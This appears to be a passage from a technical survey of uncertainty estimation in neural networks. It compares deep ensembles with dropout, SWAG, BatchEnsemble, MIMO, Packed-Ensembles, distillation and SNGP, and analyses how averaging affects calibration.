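The comparison between SWAG and five networks used raw probabilities. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that such comparisons can rank methods in almost any order, because NLL depends heavily on the temperature, which differs between methods. In the earlier example with 100 held-out images, temperature scaling cut one network's NLL from 0.95 to 0.75. A sampling method that scored 0.80 would look better than the unscaled network, but a developer could get a lower NLL by fitting only that network's temperature.

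They therefore fit a temperature for every method, including deep ensembles, which also benefit from it. They split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, then swap the halves, and repeat this five times. They avoid ranking methods by ECE because its bias may differ between models. After scaling, a single ordinary network often matched Monte Carlo dropout and K-FAC Laplace, which means that much of these methods' apparent advantage had come from a better temperature.

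To make the remaining differences easy to read, Ashukha and colleagues ask how many independently trained networks one would have to average to get the same NLL. If four networks scored 0.70 and five scored 0.68, a method that scored 0.69 would be worth 4.5. They trained more than 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to have ensembles of every size to compare with. With 100 predictions per image, the methods were worth the following numbers of networks:

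| Dataset and network | Monte Carlo dropout | K-FAC Laplace | SWAG | Snapshot ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

Averaging a hundred dropout passes through one network never did better than averaging two separately trained networks. The VGG-16 networks are an especially direct test because they were all trained with dropout. On CIFAR-10, their NLL after scaling was 0.223 whether dropout was on or off at prediction time, while an average of ten separately trained networks had an NLL of 0.148.

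SWAG matched an ensemble of three to six networks, but only with many draws. On CIFAR-100 with the 164-layer ResNet, it was equivalent to 2.6 networks with ten draws and 3.6 with 50. That is less than the near-tie with five networks that Maddox and colleagues had reported, though the training setups differed. Even where SWAG matches five networks, it needs less training but takes 50 or 100 passes per prediction instead of five.

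Snapshot ensembles, which repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate in one long run and save the weights at the end of each cycle, did far better than the methods that stay near one solution. They probably visit several valleys, which supports the view that the useful variety comes from combining networks from different valleys. They also need much more training. At 40 passes through the data per saved network, 100 networks take 4,000 passes, ten or more times as many as one ordinary network. The score for 100 saved networks may overstate how well they compare with ordinary networks, since Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the ordinary networks in that comparison needed longer training.

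Test-time augmentation, which is simpler than any of these methods, averages one network's predictions over several randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the same image. On ImageNet, a single ResNet-50 with 50 such versions had an NLL of 0.805 after scaling, the same as an ensemble of ten networks that each processed the image once. Adding K-FAC Laplace to the augmented network did not help. If there is enough compute for 50 passes through one network, varying the image may therefore help more than varying the weights, at least for photographs, which can be cropped and mirrored without changing the right answer.

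One could also combine the two kinds of variety by sampling around each member of a deep ensemble. Fort and colleagues found that this helped. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested it more widely, training 30 networks for each of five combinations of network and dataset, covering images, film reviews and molecules. They ranked five methods by NLL, where 1 is best, and averaged the ranks:

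| Networks in the ensemble | Ordinary | SWAG around each | Last-layer Laplace around each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

With a single network, SWAG was the best of the five methods and ordinary training was the worst. In ensembles of ten networks, the order was reversed. Jordahn and colleagues found much the same for Monte Carlo dropout, except on the film-review and molecule data. Sampling around one solution thus seems to partly substitute for training more networks, but it adds little or does harm once there are enough of them.

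### Recent tests of Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout has a better record in tests from 2025 and 2026 than in the image benchmarks, though most of these tests are small. On CIFAR-10, Zamyatin and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.1% for dropout and 0.7% for a deep ensemble, in line with the older results. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared the two on recordings of heart murmurs with added noise and found that the better method depended on the network design. With one design, the ensemble had an average ECE of 31.4% against 32.8% for dropout; with the other, dropout had 21.0% against 22.2% for the ensemble. Within each design, the same method was better for every type and level of noise. Errors of that size make either method's confidence nearly useless to a doctor, and the gap between them hardly matters.

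Dropout's clearest advantage over an ensemble appears in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which used networks to replace slow computer simulations of a car's bumper beam. An ensemble of ten predicted the outcomes more accurately, but its uncertainty ranges contained the true value less than half as often as they should have. Dropout with learned rates took a tenth of the computation to train, and its ranges always contained the true value. Those ranges may have been too wide, however, and the designs varied in only two measurements, which may have made the ensemble members' predictions very similar.

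*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) found a similar pattern when testing whether predictions with more variance also had larger errors. When the members of a five-network ensemble had converged to similar answers, their disagreement was a poor guide to the errors. Dropout variance still correlated moderately with error, with rank correlations between 0.21 and 0.45, because dropout adds randomness whether or not training has settled the answer. The ensemble was better where its members clearly disagreed. Dropout's uncertainty ranges were poorly calibrated until the researchers corrected them with held-out data.

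Monte Carlo dropout helps little when it acts on only a small part of the network. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) applied it only to the final classification layer of a pretrained language model that decides whether two database records describe the same thing. Few of the improvements in ECE were statistically significant. All the passes started from the same features, so their predictions were highly correlated and averaging them changed little.

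## The case for building the ensemble into one network

Monte Carlo dropout draws all its predictions from around one solution, while separately trained ensemble members reach different solutions but each need their own weights. Researchers have therefore tried to fit members that differ this much into a model not much larger than one network, or to train one network to behave like an ensemble.

### BatchEnsemble

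Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, combined the weight matrix that all members share with each member's two short lists of multipliers as follows:

weights of member i = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

Here W is the shared matrix, rᵢ holds one number for each input, sᵢ holds one for each output, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the multipliers for four members increase the number of weights by less than 1%. Ensembles of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a pretrained language model, also combine shared weights with a small change for each member.

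The computer multiplies the inputs by rᵢ, applies W, and multiplies the outputs by sᵢ, so it never has to build the separate matrices. If a unit receives the inputs 3 and 2 through shared weights of 2 and 1, its total is 8 when all of a member's factors are 1. Changing the factor for the second input to −1 lowers the total to 4, while input factors of 1.1 and 0.9 give 8.4, almost the same as the original total. Wen and colleagues start every factor at +1 or −1 at random, so the members are very different when training begins.

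Their tests used four members and a 32-layer ResNet with extra filters. The results, in percent, were:

| | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 95.31 | 95.72 | 95.94 | 96.30 |
| CIFAR-10 ECE | 3.27 | 2.89 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 78.32 | 78.89 | 80.32 | 81.02 |
| CIFAR-100 ECE | 9.28 | 8.99 | 8.89 | 6.82 |

BatchEnsemble achieved about two thirds of the ensemble's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on CIFAR-100. It achieved nearly all of the ensemble's improvement in ECE on CIFAR-10 but only a sixth on CIFAR-100. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was about as accurate as dropout and better calibrated as the corruption grew. Combining the two came close to the full ensemble. In machine translation, BatchEnsemble slightly lowered the loss on held-out text, but the translations scored no better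 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

BatchEnsemble compared best with a full ensemble when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, a single network reached 69.4% accuracy, BatchEnsemble 76.75% and the ensemble 76.77%. BatchEnsemble's members also disagreed about as often as separate networks did. Wen and colleagues explain that with few examples the weights stay close to their initial values, so the members' diversity depends mostly on those values.

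### Subnetworks that share one pass

BatchEnsemble still processes every input once per member, while MIMO (multi-input multi-output) needs a single pass. In *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) started from the observation that pruning can remove 70 to 80% of a trained network's connections without hurting its accuracy, which leaves room for three or four smaller networks inside the original.

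MIMO changes only the first and last layers. With three members, the network takes three images at once and gives three predictions. During training the images are independent random draws, say a cat, a truck and a frog, and each output has to label its own image. The truck doesn't help label the cat, so training pushes each output to rely on features of its own image alone. To classify a new photograph, one feeds it in three times and averages the three outputs. In a network with 36.5 million weights, the changes to the two layers add 0.03% to the weights and 0.01% to the computation.

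Havasi and colleagues tested whether the members stay separate inside the network. They changed one input while holding the others fixed, and nearly every internal signal responded to only one of the inputs. The members also disagreed with each other about as often as separately trained networks do. When they instead put three output layers on a network with one ordinary input, the three layers made almost identical predictions.

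The members compete for space, so performance peaks at two to four of them. ResNet-50 had too little spare capacity for even two independent members on ImageNet. Havasi and colleagues got around this by giving both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training, which lets the members share features but makes them less independent. Their ECE results, in percent, compare MIMO with BatchEnsemble and with a deep ensemble of four:

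| Test images | One network | BatchEnsemble | MIMO | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 15.3 | 12.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 23.9 | 19.1 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 5.1 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, MIMO was close to the ensemble or better, except on corrupted CIFAR-10, where it achieved about 60% of the ensemble's improvement over one network. On ImageNet it matched the ensemble's accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for one network, but its calibration on corrupted images was no better than one network's. TreeNet, a simpler design whose members share the early layers but have separate later ones, had an ECE of 7.3% on those images and took about a third longer than one network to make a prediction.

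*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) separates the ensemble members within one network by using grouped layers, which divide their inputs and outputs into groups and connect them only within each group. If every layer has the same four groups, no signal passes between groups, so the network consists of four small networks that a chip runs side by side.

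Splitting a layer of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs into four groups leaves four blocks of 250 by 250, or 250,000 weights instead of a million. Members that small may be weak, so Laurent and colleagues widen the whole network by a factor α. They can also split each member's layers into γ further groups, which saves weights again. Relative to one ordinary network, the number of weights is roughly

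α² / (M · γ)

With four members and α = 2, the packed network is the same size as one ordinary network. With α = 4 it is a full deep ensemble, and with α = γ = 2, the setting in most of the CIFAR tests, it is about half the size of one network. The actual saving is somewhat smaller:

| Dataset and network | Measure | One network | Packed-Ensembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Weights (millions) | 23.5 | 14.6 | 94.1 |
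| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ECE (%) | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ECE (%) | 8.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ECE (%) | 9.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The packed ResNet-50 matched the deep ensemble with about 16% as many weights. ResNet-18 was apparently too small to divide by four for a task with 100 classes.

On ImageNet, a packed ResNet-50 was barely more accurate than a single network (77.9% against 77.8%), while the deep ensemble reached 79.2%. Both were worse calibrated than the single network on ordinary photographs, with an ECE of 18.0% for the packed network and 23.3% for the deep ensemble, against 12.1% for the single network. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, both were better calibrated, with 2.2% and 1.8% against 8.2%. This would be expected if the single networks were already underconfident on familiar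 photographs, because averaging lowers confidence further.

Getting this result may not require special layers. Havasi and colleagues also trained four separate networks with half the usual number of filters, which together need about as much arithmetic as one full network. Their ECE on corrupted images was close to the full ensemble's on CIFAR-10, at 8.9%, and better on CIFAR-100, at 11.1%. Wen and colleagues had less success when they made the members shallower instead of narrower. Their four 14-layer networks reached 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 80.3% for a 32-layer BatchEnsemble that used slightly less memory.

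### Snapshots and distillation

Gao Huang and colleagues introduced snapshot ensembles in 2017 to reduce the training needed by taking all the members from one run. The learning rate rises at the start of each training cycle, which should move the network out of its current local minimum before the developer saves the next member.

The results depend heavily on the length of the cycles. Ashukha and colleagues had good results with snapshots, but gave each one 40 passes through the data. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, trained eight snapshots in 200 passes, the same total as for one network, so each got 25. Their ensemble was slightly less accurate than a single network (97.2% against 97.7%) and had the same NLL. The early snapshots disagreed with the rest but were poor classifiers, and the later ones were nearly identical.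 Wen and colleagues also point out that transformers need their own learning-rate schedule and cannot easily follow the cycles.

Distillation does the opposite, using more computation in training to reduce the computation needed for prediction. Cristian Bucila and colleagues compressed large ensembles into small models in 2006, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues developed the idea for neural networks in 2015. One first trains the ensemble, then trains a new network, the student, on the ensemble's averaged probabilities instead of the labels. One can then discard the ensemble.

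A student trained only on the ensemble's average prediction doesn't learn how much the members disagree. Andrey Malinin and colleagues addressed this with ensemble distribution distillation. Their student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and is trained to make the members' predictions as likely as possible under it. With two classes, the distribution has two parameters. If all the members predict close to 50%, both parameters become very large and the distribution is a narrow peak at one half. If half the members predict 99% and the other half 1%, the best fit has both parameters at about 0.24, which concentrates the probability near 0 and 1. The student's output therefore indicates how much the members would have disagreed, and Malinin and colleagues found that this helped to detect unfamiliar inputs.

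The ensemble's members mostly agree on the training images, so a student trained only on those images gets few examples of the disagreement that makes the ensemble useful on other inputs. Adding other images would help, and they need no labels because the ensemble supplies the targets.

### Lower confidence far from the training data

Jeremiah Liu and colleagues (2020) designed SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, to reproduce one useful effect of an ensemble without using any members. The aim is for confidence to fall as inputs become less like the training data.

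An ordinary network has no particular reason to do this. To tell cats from dogs it needs only the features that separate them, so it may give a house number nearly the same last-layer features as a cat. SNGP first limits how far the layers can squeeze different inputs together. Many image networks use residual layers, which add a correction f to their input, so that h(x) = x + f(x). If the correction never changes by more than c times the change in the input, and c is below 1, then

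(1 − c) · |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + c) · |x − x′|

Two inputs that are far apart therefore cannot end up at the same point. During training, a step called spectral normalisation enforces the limit by regularly calculating how much each weight matrix can stretch its input and shrinking any matrix that can stretch it too much. The guarantee is loose in a deep network. With c = 0.5 and ten residual layers, a distance could still shrink by a factor of 1,000.

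SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which gives each logit a variance σ² as well as a mean. The variance is small near training examples and rises to a fixed maximum far from them. A standard approximation turns this into a confidence by dividing the logits by

√(1 + πσ² / 8)

The logits are divided by a number that grows with their variance, which works as a temperature that depends on the input. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.94 with no variance. With a variance of 10, the divisor is 2.2 and the confidence falls to 0.70.

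Liu and colleagues reported that SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs on image and language tasks, and better than other single-network methods of the time. But SNGP trains only one network, so it cannot correct that network's mistakes by averaging its predictions with those of other networks.

### What each design saves

The approximate costs relative to one network, for four members (three for MIMO), are:

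| Design | Training | Storage | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.5 to 4 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 4 |
| MIMO | about 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Packed-Ensembles | about 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Distillation | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| SNGP | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

MIMO's members make predictions with almost no extra compute, but Havasi and colleagues fed the network each image several times per pass and trained it for longer, so training took about as much compute as training an ensemble.

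BatchEnsemble's training time depends on how the images are divided among its members. Wen and colleagues split each batch among the members and compensated with 50% more passes over the data. Zamyatin and colleagues gave every image to every member, and training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for a deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

BatchEnsemble's speed at prediction varies even more. Wen and colleagues reported that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks, because a chip can process all members in one batch. Havasi and colleagues measured no gain on one of Google's TPU chips, where BatchEnsemble took 2.55 milliseconds per image, four separate networks took 2.54 and one network took 0.63. In Thuy and Benoit's test, eight members took only 50% longer than one, but the network had 80,865 weights and probably left most of the chip idle, so the extra members could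 use the spare capacity. With a network large enough to keep the chip busy, the only dependable saving is storage.

### Whether BatchEnsemble's members really differ

Saving storage is worth little if the members all say the same thing. Zamyatin and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a ResNet-18 that they trained for 75 passes on CIFAR-10. They used four members, or four dropout passes, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The corrupted images had the strongest of the five levels of corruption:

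| | One network | BatchEnsemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, clean images (%) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| ECE, corrupted images (%) | 32.3 | 30.8 | 25.1 | 20.6 |
| NLL, corrupted images | 2.55 | 2.36 | 2.05 | 1.68 |
| Accuracy, corrupted images (%) | 55.8 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Divergence between members, corrupted images | none | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| Divergence between members, house numbers | none | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.277 |

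BatchEnsemble's calibration on corrupted images was within the margin of error of a single network's. Its members' predictions diverged from one another less than a twentieth as much as those of separate networks, and far less than dropout's.

Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits to examine the members directly. BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed on ordinary digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. The members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both respects.

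They also give a mathematical reason to expect little variety among the members. If one BatchEnsemble member's weights are divided by another's, entry by entry, every row of the result must be a multiple of every other row. For example, if one member's weights in a two-by-two layer are all 1, another's cannot be 1 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. BatchEnsemble therefore cannot produce most of the combinations of weights that a deep ensemble could. This restriction is on the weights, so it does not settle whether the members must make similar predictions.

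The original tests of BatchEnsemble, by Wen and colleagues, were much more favourable, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. Wen and colleagues used a wider and deeper network and trained it for 250 to 375 passes through the data. The results of Havasi and colleagues partly fit this explanation. In their tests, which used a network of 36.5 million weights, BatchEnsemble achieved about a third of the ensemble's improvement in ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 and nearly half on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with about an eighth in the test by Zamyatin and colleagues. On ImageNet, however, it was slightly worse calibrated than a single network.

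Thuy and Benoit's results are hard to explain by scale. They trained a LeNet-5, more than a hundred times smaller than ResNet-18, to recognise five industrial parts, such as a hammer and a hook, in computer-generated images of 32 by 32 pixels:

| | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 97.7 | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble of eight | 98.5 | 0.044 |
| BatchEnsemble of eight | 98.7 | 0.050 |
| MIMO with three members | 96.6 | 0.106 |

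MIMO did worse than one network, as expected of a network with no spare capacity. BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble, and its members disagreed about as much as the deep ensemble's did on ten kinds of part missing from the training data, such as gears and forks. When Thuy and Benoit mixed known and unknown parts and kept only the predictions with the lowest uncertainty, BatchEnsemble was more accurate than the deep ensemble at every threshold. However, the task was easy, and they did not report ECE. They also had only 5,100 training images, about as many as in the smallest CIFAR-10 test by Wen and colleagues, where BatchEnsemble had also kept up with the deep ensemble.

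Another difference between the studies is how they started the members' factors. Thuy and Benoit used random signs, as Wen and colleagues describe. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the factors from a normal distribution around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, following the original software. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared these choices on clean CIFAR-10 images, using four members and a network with 2.7 million weights, about a quarter as many as ResNet-18:

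| Starting factors | Error (%) | ECE (%) | Divergence between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 0.007 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 0.026 |
| Random signs | 7.9 | 2.0 | 0.106 |
| Deep ensemble, for comparison | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.086 |

With random signs, BatchEnsemble's members diverged even more than separate networks did, and its calibration came close to the deep ensemble's. Its error rate was still higher than the deep ensemble's, so some of the divergence probably came from weaker members. This network was smaller than the one Zamyatin and colleagues used and trained for only about 40 passes, so neither size nor training time can fully explain their result. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with normal starts ended after 12 to 14 passes, when their results on held-out data no longer improved.

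The starting factors probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies and may also affect other published results. Laurent and colleagues found BatchEnsemble less accurate than a single network in most of their tests. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble reached 66.6% accuracy and the single network 78.3%. Zamyatin and colleagues took their default settings from the software library that Laurent's group released, so the two negative results are not fully independent. Fredsgaard and Schmidt report that some very large vision models also draw their starting factors from a normal distribution, in one case under the label "random sign initialization". They found no direct comparison of normal and random-sign starts at that scale.

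## Whether averaging improves calibration or only lowers confidence

Most early studies found that deep ensembles were better calibrated than single networks. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argue that this was because averaging makes predictions less confident, not because of any special property of ensembles. Lower confidence improves calibration when the members are overconfident, as they were in those studies, but worsens it when they are already calibrated or underconfident.

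### Two calibrated models with a miscalibrated average

Suppose half of a set of photographs show cats and half show dogs, and each photograph contains two independent clues, the ears and the tail. Each clue points to the right animal 80% of the time. One model uses only the ears and the other only the tail. Each gives a probability of 0.8 to the animal its clue points to, so both are perfectly calibrated.

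Suppose two models classify photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and each relies on a different clue that is right 80% of the time, independently of the other for each animal. When both models give "cat" a probability of 0.8, so does their average. But two clues that agree are stronger evidence than one. Both point to "cat" for 64% of the cats (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the dogs (0.2 × 0.2), so the animal is a cat in 64 of 68 such cases, or 94%. When the clues disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. The models agree on 68% of the photographs, so the average has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.68 × 0.14, or 9.6%, all of it from underconfidence.

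Anyone who saw both clues could work out the 94%. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, explain that it is best to combine the information behind the forecasts, but that this is often impossible because the forecasters supply only their probabilities. The example exaggerates the problem for deep ensembles because their members all see the whole image, but separately trained networks may still rely on different features.

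Statisticians knew about the effect before deep ensembles existed. Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan showed that averaging tends to make forecasts more spread out, which is why it works well when the individual forecasts are too narrow. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) applies the same results to neural networks. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the opposite risk, that the average of overconfident experts may stay overconfident if they rarely disagree.

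### The deviation from calibration

Rahaman and Thiery measure the effect with a score for two-class problems. Let y be 1 if the photograph shows a cat and 0 if it shows a dog, and let p be the probability that a model gives to "cat". The deviation from calibration, DC, is

DC = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

DC is the Brier score for one class minus what that score would be on average if the outcomes followed the model's probabilities. An overconfident model has a higher Brier score than that average, so its DC is positive, and an underconfident model has a negative DC. DC is also the average of (c − a)(2c − 1), where c is the confidence and a is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The factor 2c − 1 gives excess confidence more weight in more confident predictions. A calibrated model has a DC of zero, but a model with a DC of zero may not be calibrated, because overconfidence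 in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others.

To see what averaging does, expand the expression, using the fact that y² = y:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = y − p − 2yp + 2p²

The terms y, −p and −2yp have the same value for the ensemble as they have on average for its members, because they contain p at most to the first power. Only 2p² differs. The square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares, and the difference is the variance. Therefore

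DC of the ensemble = average DC of the members − 2 × (variance of the members' predictions, averaged over inputs)

Rahaman and Thiery write the last term equivalently as the average squared difference between two members' predictions, over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. In the example, the models disagree on 32% of the photographs, where their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.09. The average variance over all photographs is therefore 0.0288. The members' DC is 0, and subtracting twice the average variance gives the ensemble a DC of −0.0576. An ensemble of calibrated members always has a negative DC unless their predictions are identical.

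Half of this drop comes from the ensemble's lower Brier score and half from its more spread-out probabilities. The disagreement that improves the ensemble's score also makes it underconfident. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2024) proves similar results for a large family of scores that includes the Brier score but not the NLL. Greater diversity therefore cannot fix the underconfidence of an ensemble whose members are calibrated.

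### A limit on accuracy

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at accuracy. They consider a minimal form of calibration, in which the average confidence over a whole dataset equals the accuracy. An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. If the ensemble and all its members are calibrated in this sense, then

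ensemble's accuracy = ensemble's confidence ≤ members' average confidence = members' average accuracy

If an ensemble and its members are all calibrated, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member. So if averaging calibrated members raises accuracy by five percentage points, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least five points on average. The underconfidence can exceed the accuracy gain. In the two-clue example, averaging leaves accuracy at 80% but lowers average confidence to 70%.

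The problem concerns confidence in the top class. If each member's average probability for "cat" equals the share of cats in the data, so does the ensemble's, because it is the mean of the members' averages. Wu and Gales simulated ten perfectly calibrated members on a million examples with four classes, and the average of the members' predictions was miscalibrated. They acknowledge that their limit on accuracy applies only in special cases, such as calibration over a whole dataset, and that there is no complete theoretical answer yet.

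### Tests on ordinary networks

Rahaman and Thiery tested the argument with ResNets trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images:

| | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Members, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of the scaled members | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
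| Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The first two rows match the early studies, in which averaging reduced the ECE. But averaging probably turned overconfident members into an underconfident ensemble. The members' average confidence was at most 80.6% (their accuracy plus their ECE), so the ensemble's was too. The ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, so it was overconfident by at most about two points on average, much less than its ECE of 5.9%.

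Calibrating the members before averaging them made the ensemble's calibration much worse. Averaging still raised accuracy by 7.6 points, but the members were no longer overconfident, so the ensemble became underconfident. Its ECE was more than six times that of the scaled members, although its NLL and Brier score were better.

Wu and Gales compared designs that differ in how overconfident they are on their own. They trained on 45,000 images and kept 5,000 for fitting temperatures. Their ECE results, in percent, include:

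| Dataset and network | Members | Ensemble | Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 2.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-100 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 2.1 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Guo and colleagues had found LeNet, a small, older design, to be fairly well calibrated. Averaging raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42% to 49% but quadrupled its ECE. The larger networks were overconfident, and averaging helped them all. For DenseNet-121, it reduced confidence by almost exactly the right amount, so temperature scaling gave no further improvement. Whether averaging makes the right correction depends on how overconfident the members are after training.

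Wu and Gales chose the temperatures that gave the lowest ECE on the held-out images. With DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-100, this reduced the ECE on the test images but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Rahaman and Thiery fitted theirs by minimising the NLL, which avoids worsening a proper score to get a better ECE.

### Mixup training

Some modern training methods produce ensemble members that are underconfident even before averaging. Mixup, which is common in image classification, trains a network on blends of two images and of their labels. A blend of 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The shares are random, and a setting called α controls how even they tend to be.

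Mixup trains a network on blends of images and their labels. This makes the network more accurate and less likely to memorise its training data, but it also teaches it to spread its probabilities over several classes. The photographs it classifies in use are not blended, so its confidence in those predictions is often too low. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, mixup reduced the ECE of a single network from 20.7% to 7.0% and raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5%. Averaging the predictions of several mixup-trained networks lowers confidence further.

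Rahaman and Thiery focused on small training sets, where training many networks is cheap. They averaged 30 networks trained with strong mixup (α = 1):

| Dataset and number of images | ECE, members (%) | ECE, ensemble (%) | ECE, temperature after averaging (%) | NLL, members | NLL, ensemble | NLL, temperature after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 4.9 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
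| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 5.4 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.18 | 1.91 | 1.79 |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5,000 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Imagenette (part of ImageNet), 1,000 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Handwritten digits, 500 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Averaging raised the ECE and lowered the NLL on all five datasets. A small ensemble is enough to cause most of the increase in ECE. On CIFAR-10, the ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for 15. This levelling off resembles the (1 − 1/M) rule, as one would expect if both the benefit of averaging and the underconfidence come from the variance among members.

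Methods that sample from one network have the same problem. When networks were trained with mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging raised ECE from 4.9% to 9.1% for Monte Carlo dropout and from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG.

### One temperature after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery recommend training the members separately, averaging their probabilities, and then fitting one temperature to the result, a procedure they call pool-then-calibrate. An average of probabilities has no logits of its own, but its logarithms can serve instead. Dividing them by T and applying softmax is the same as raising each averaged probability p̄ₖ to the power 1/T and rescaling:

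probability of class k = p̄ₖ^(1/T) / (p̄₁^(1/T) + p̄₂^(1/T) + …)

With T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the example with the two clues, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, and an average of 0.5 stays at 0.5, both of which are exactly right. The correction will not be exact for a real ensemble, but one in the same direction is often needed, and the best temperature was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments. Mattei and Loureiro's precaution of keeping T at 1 or above for small held-out sets would rule out this correction.

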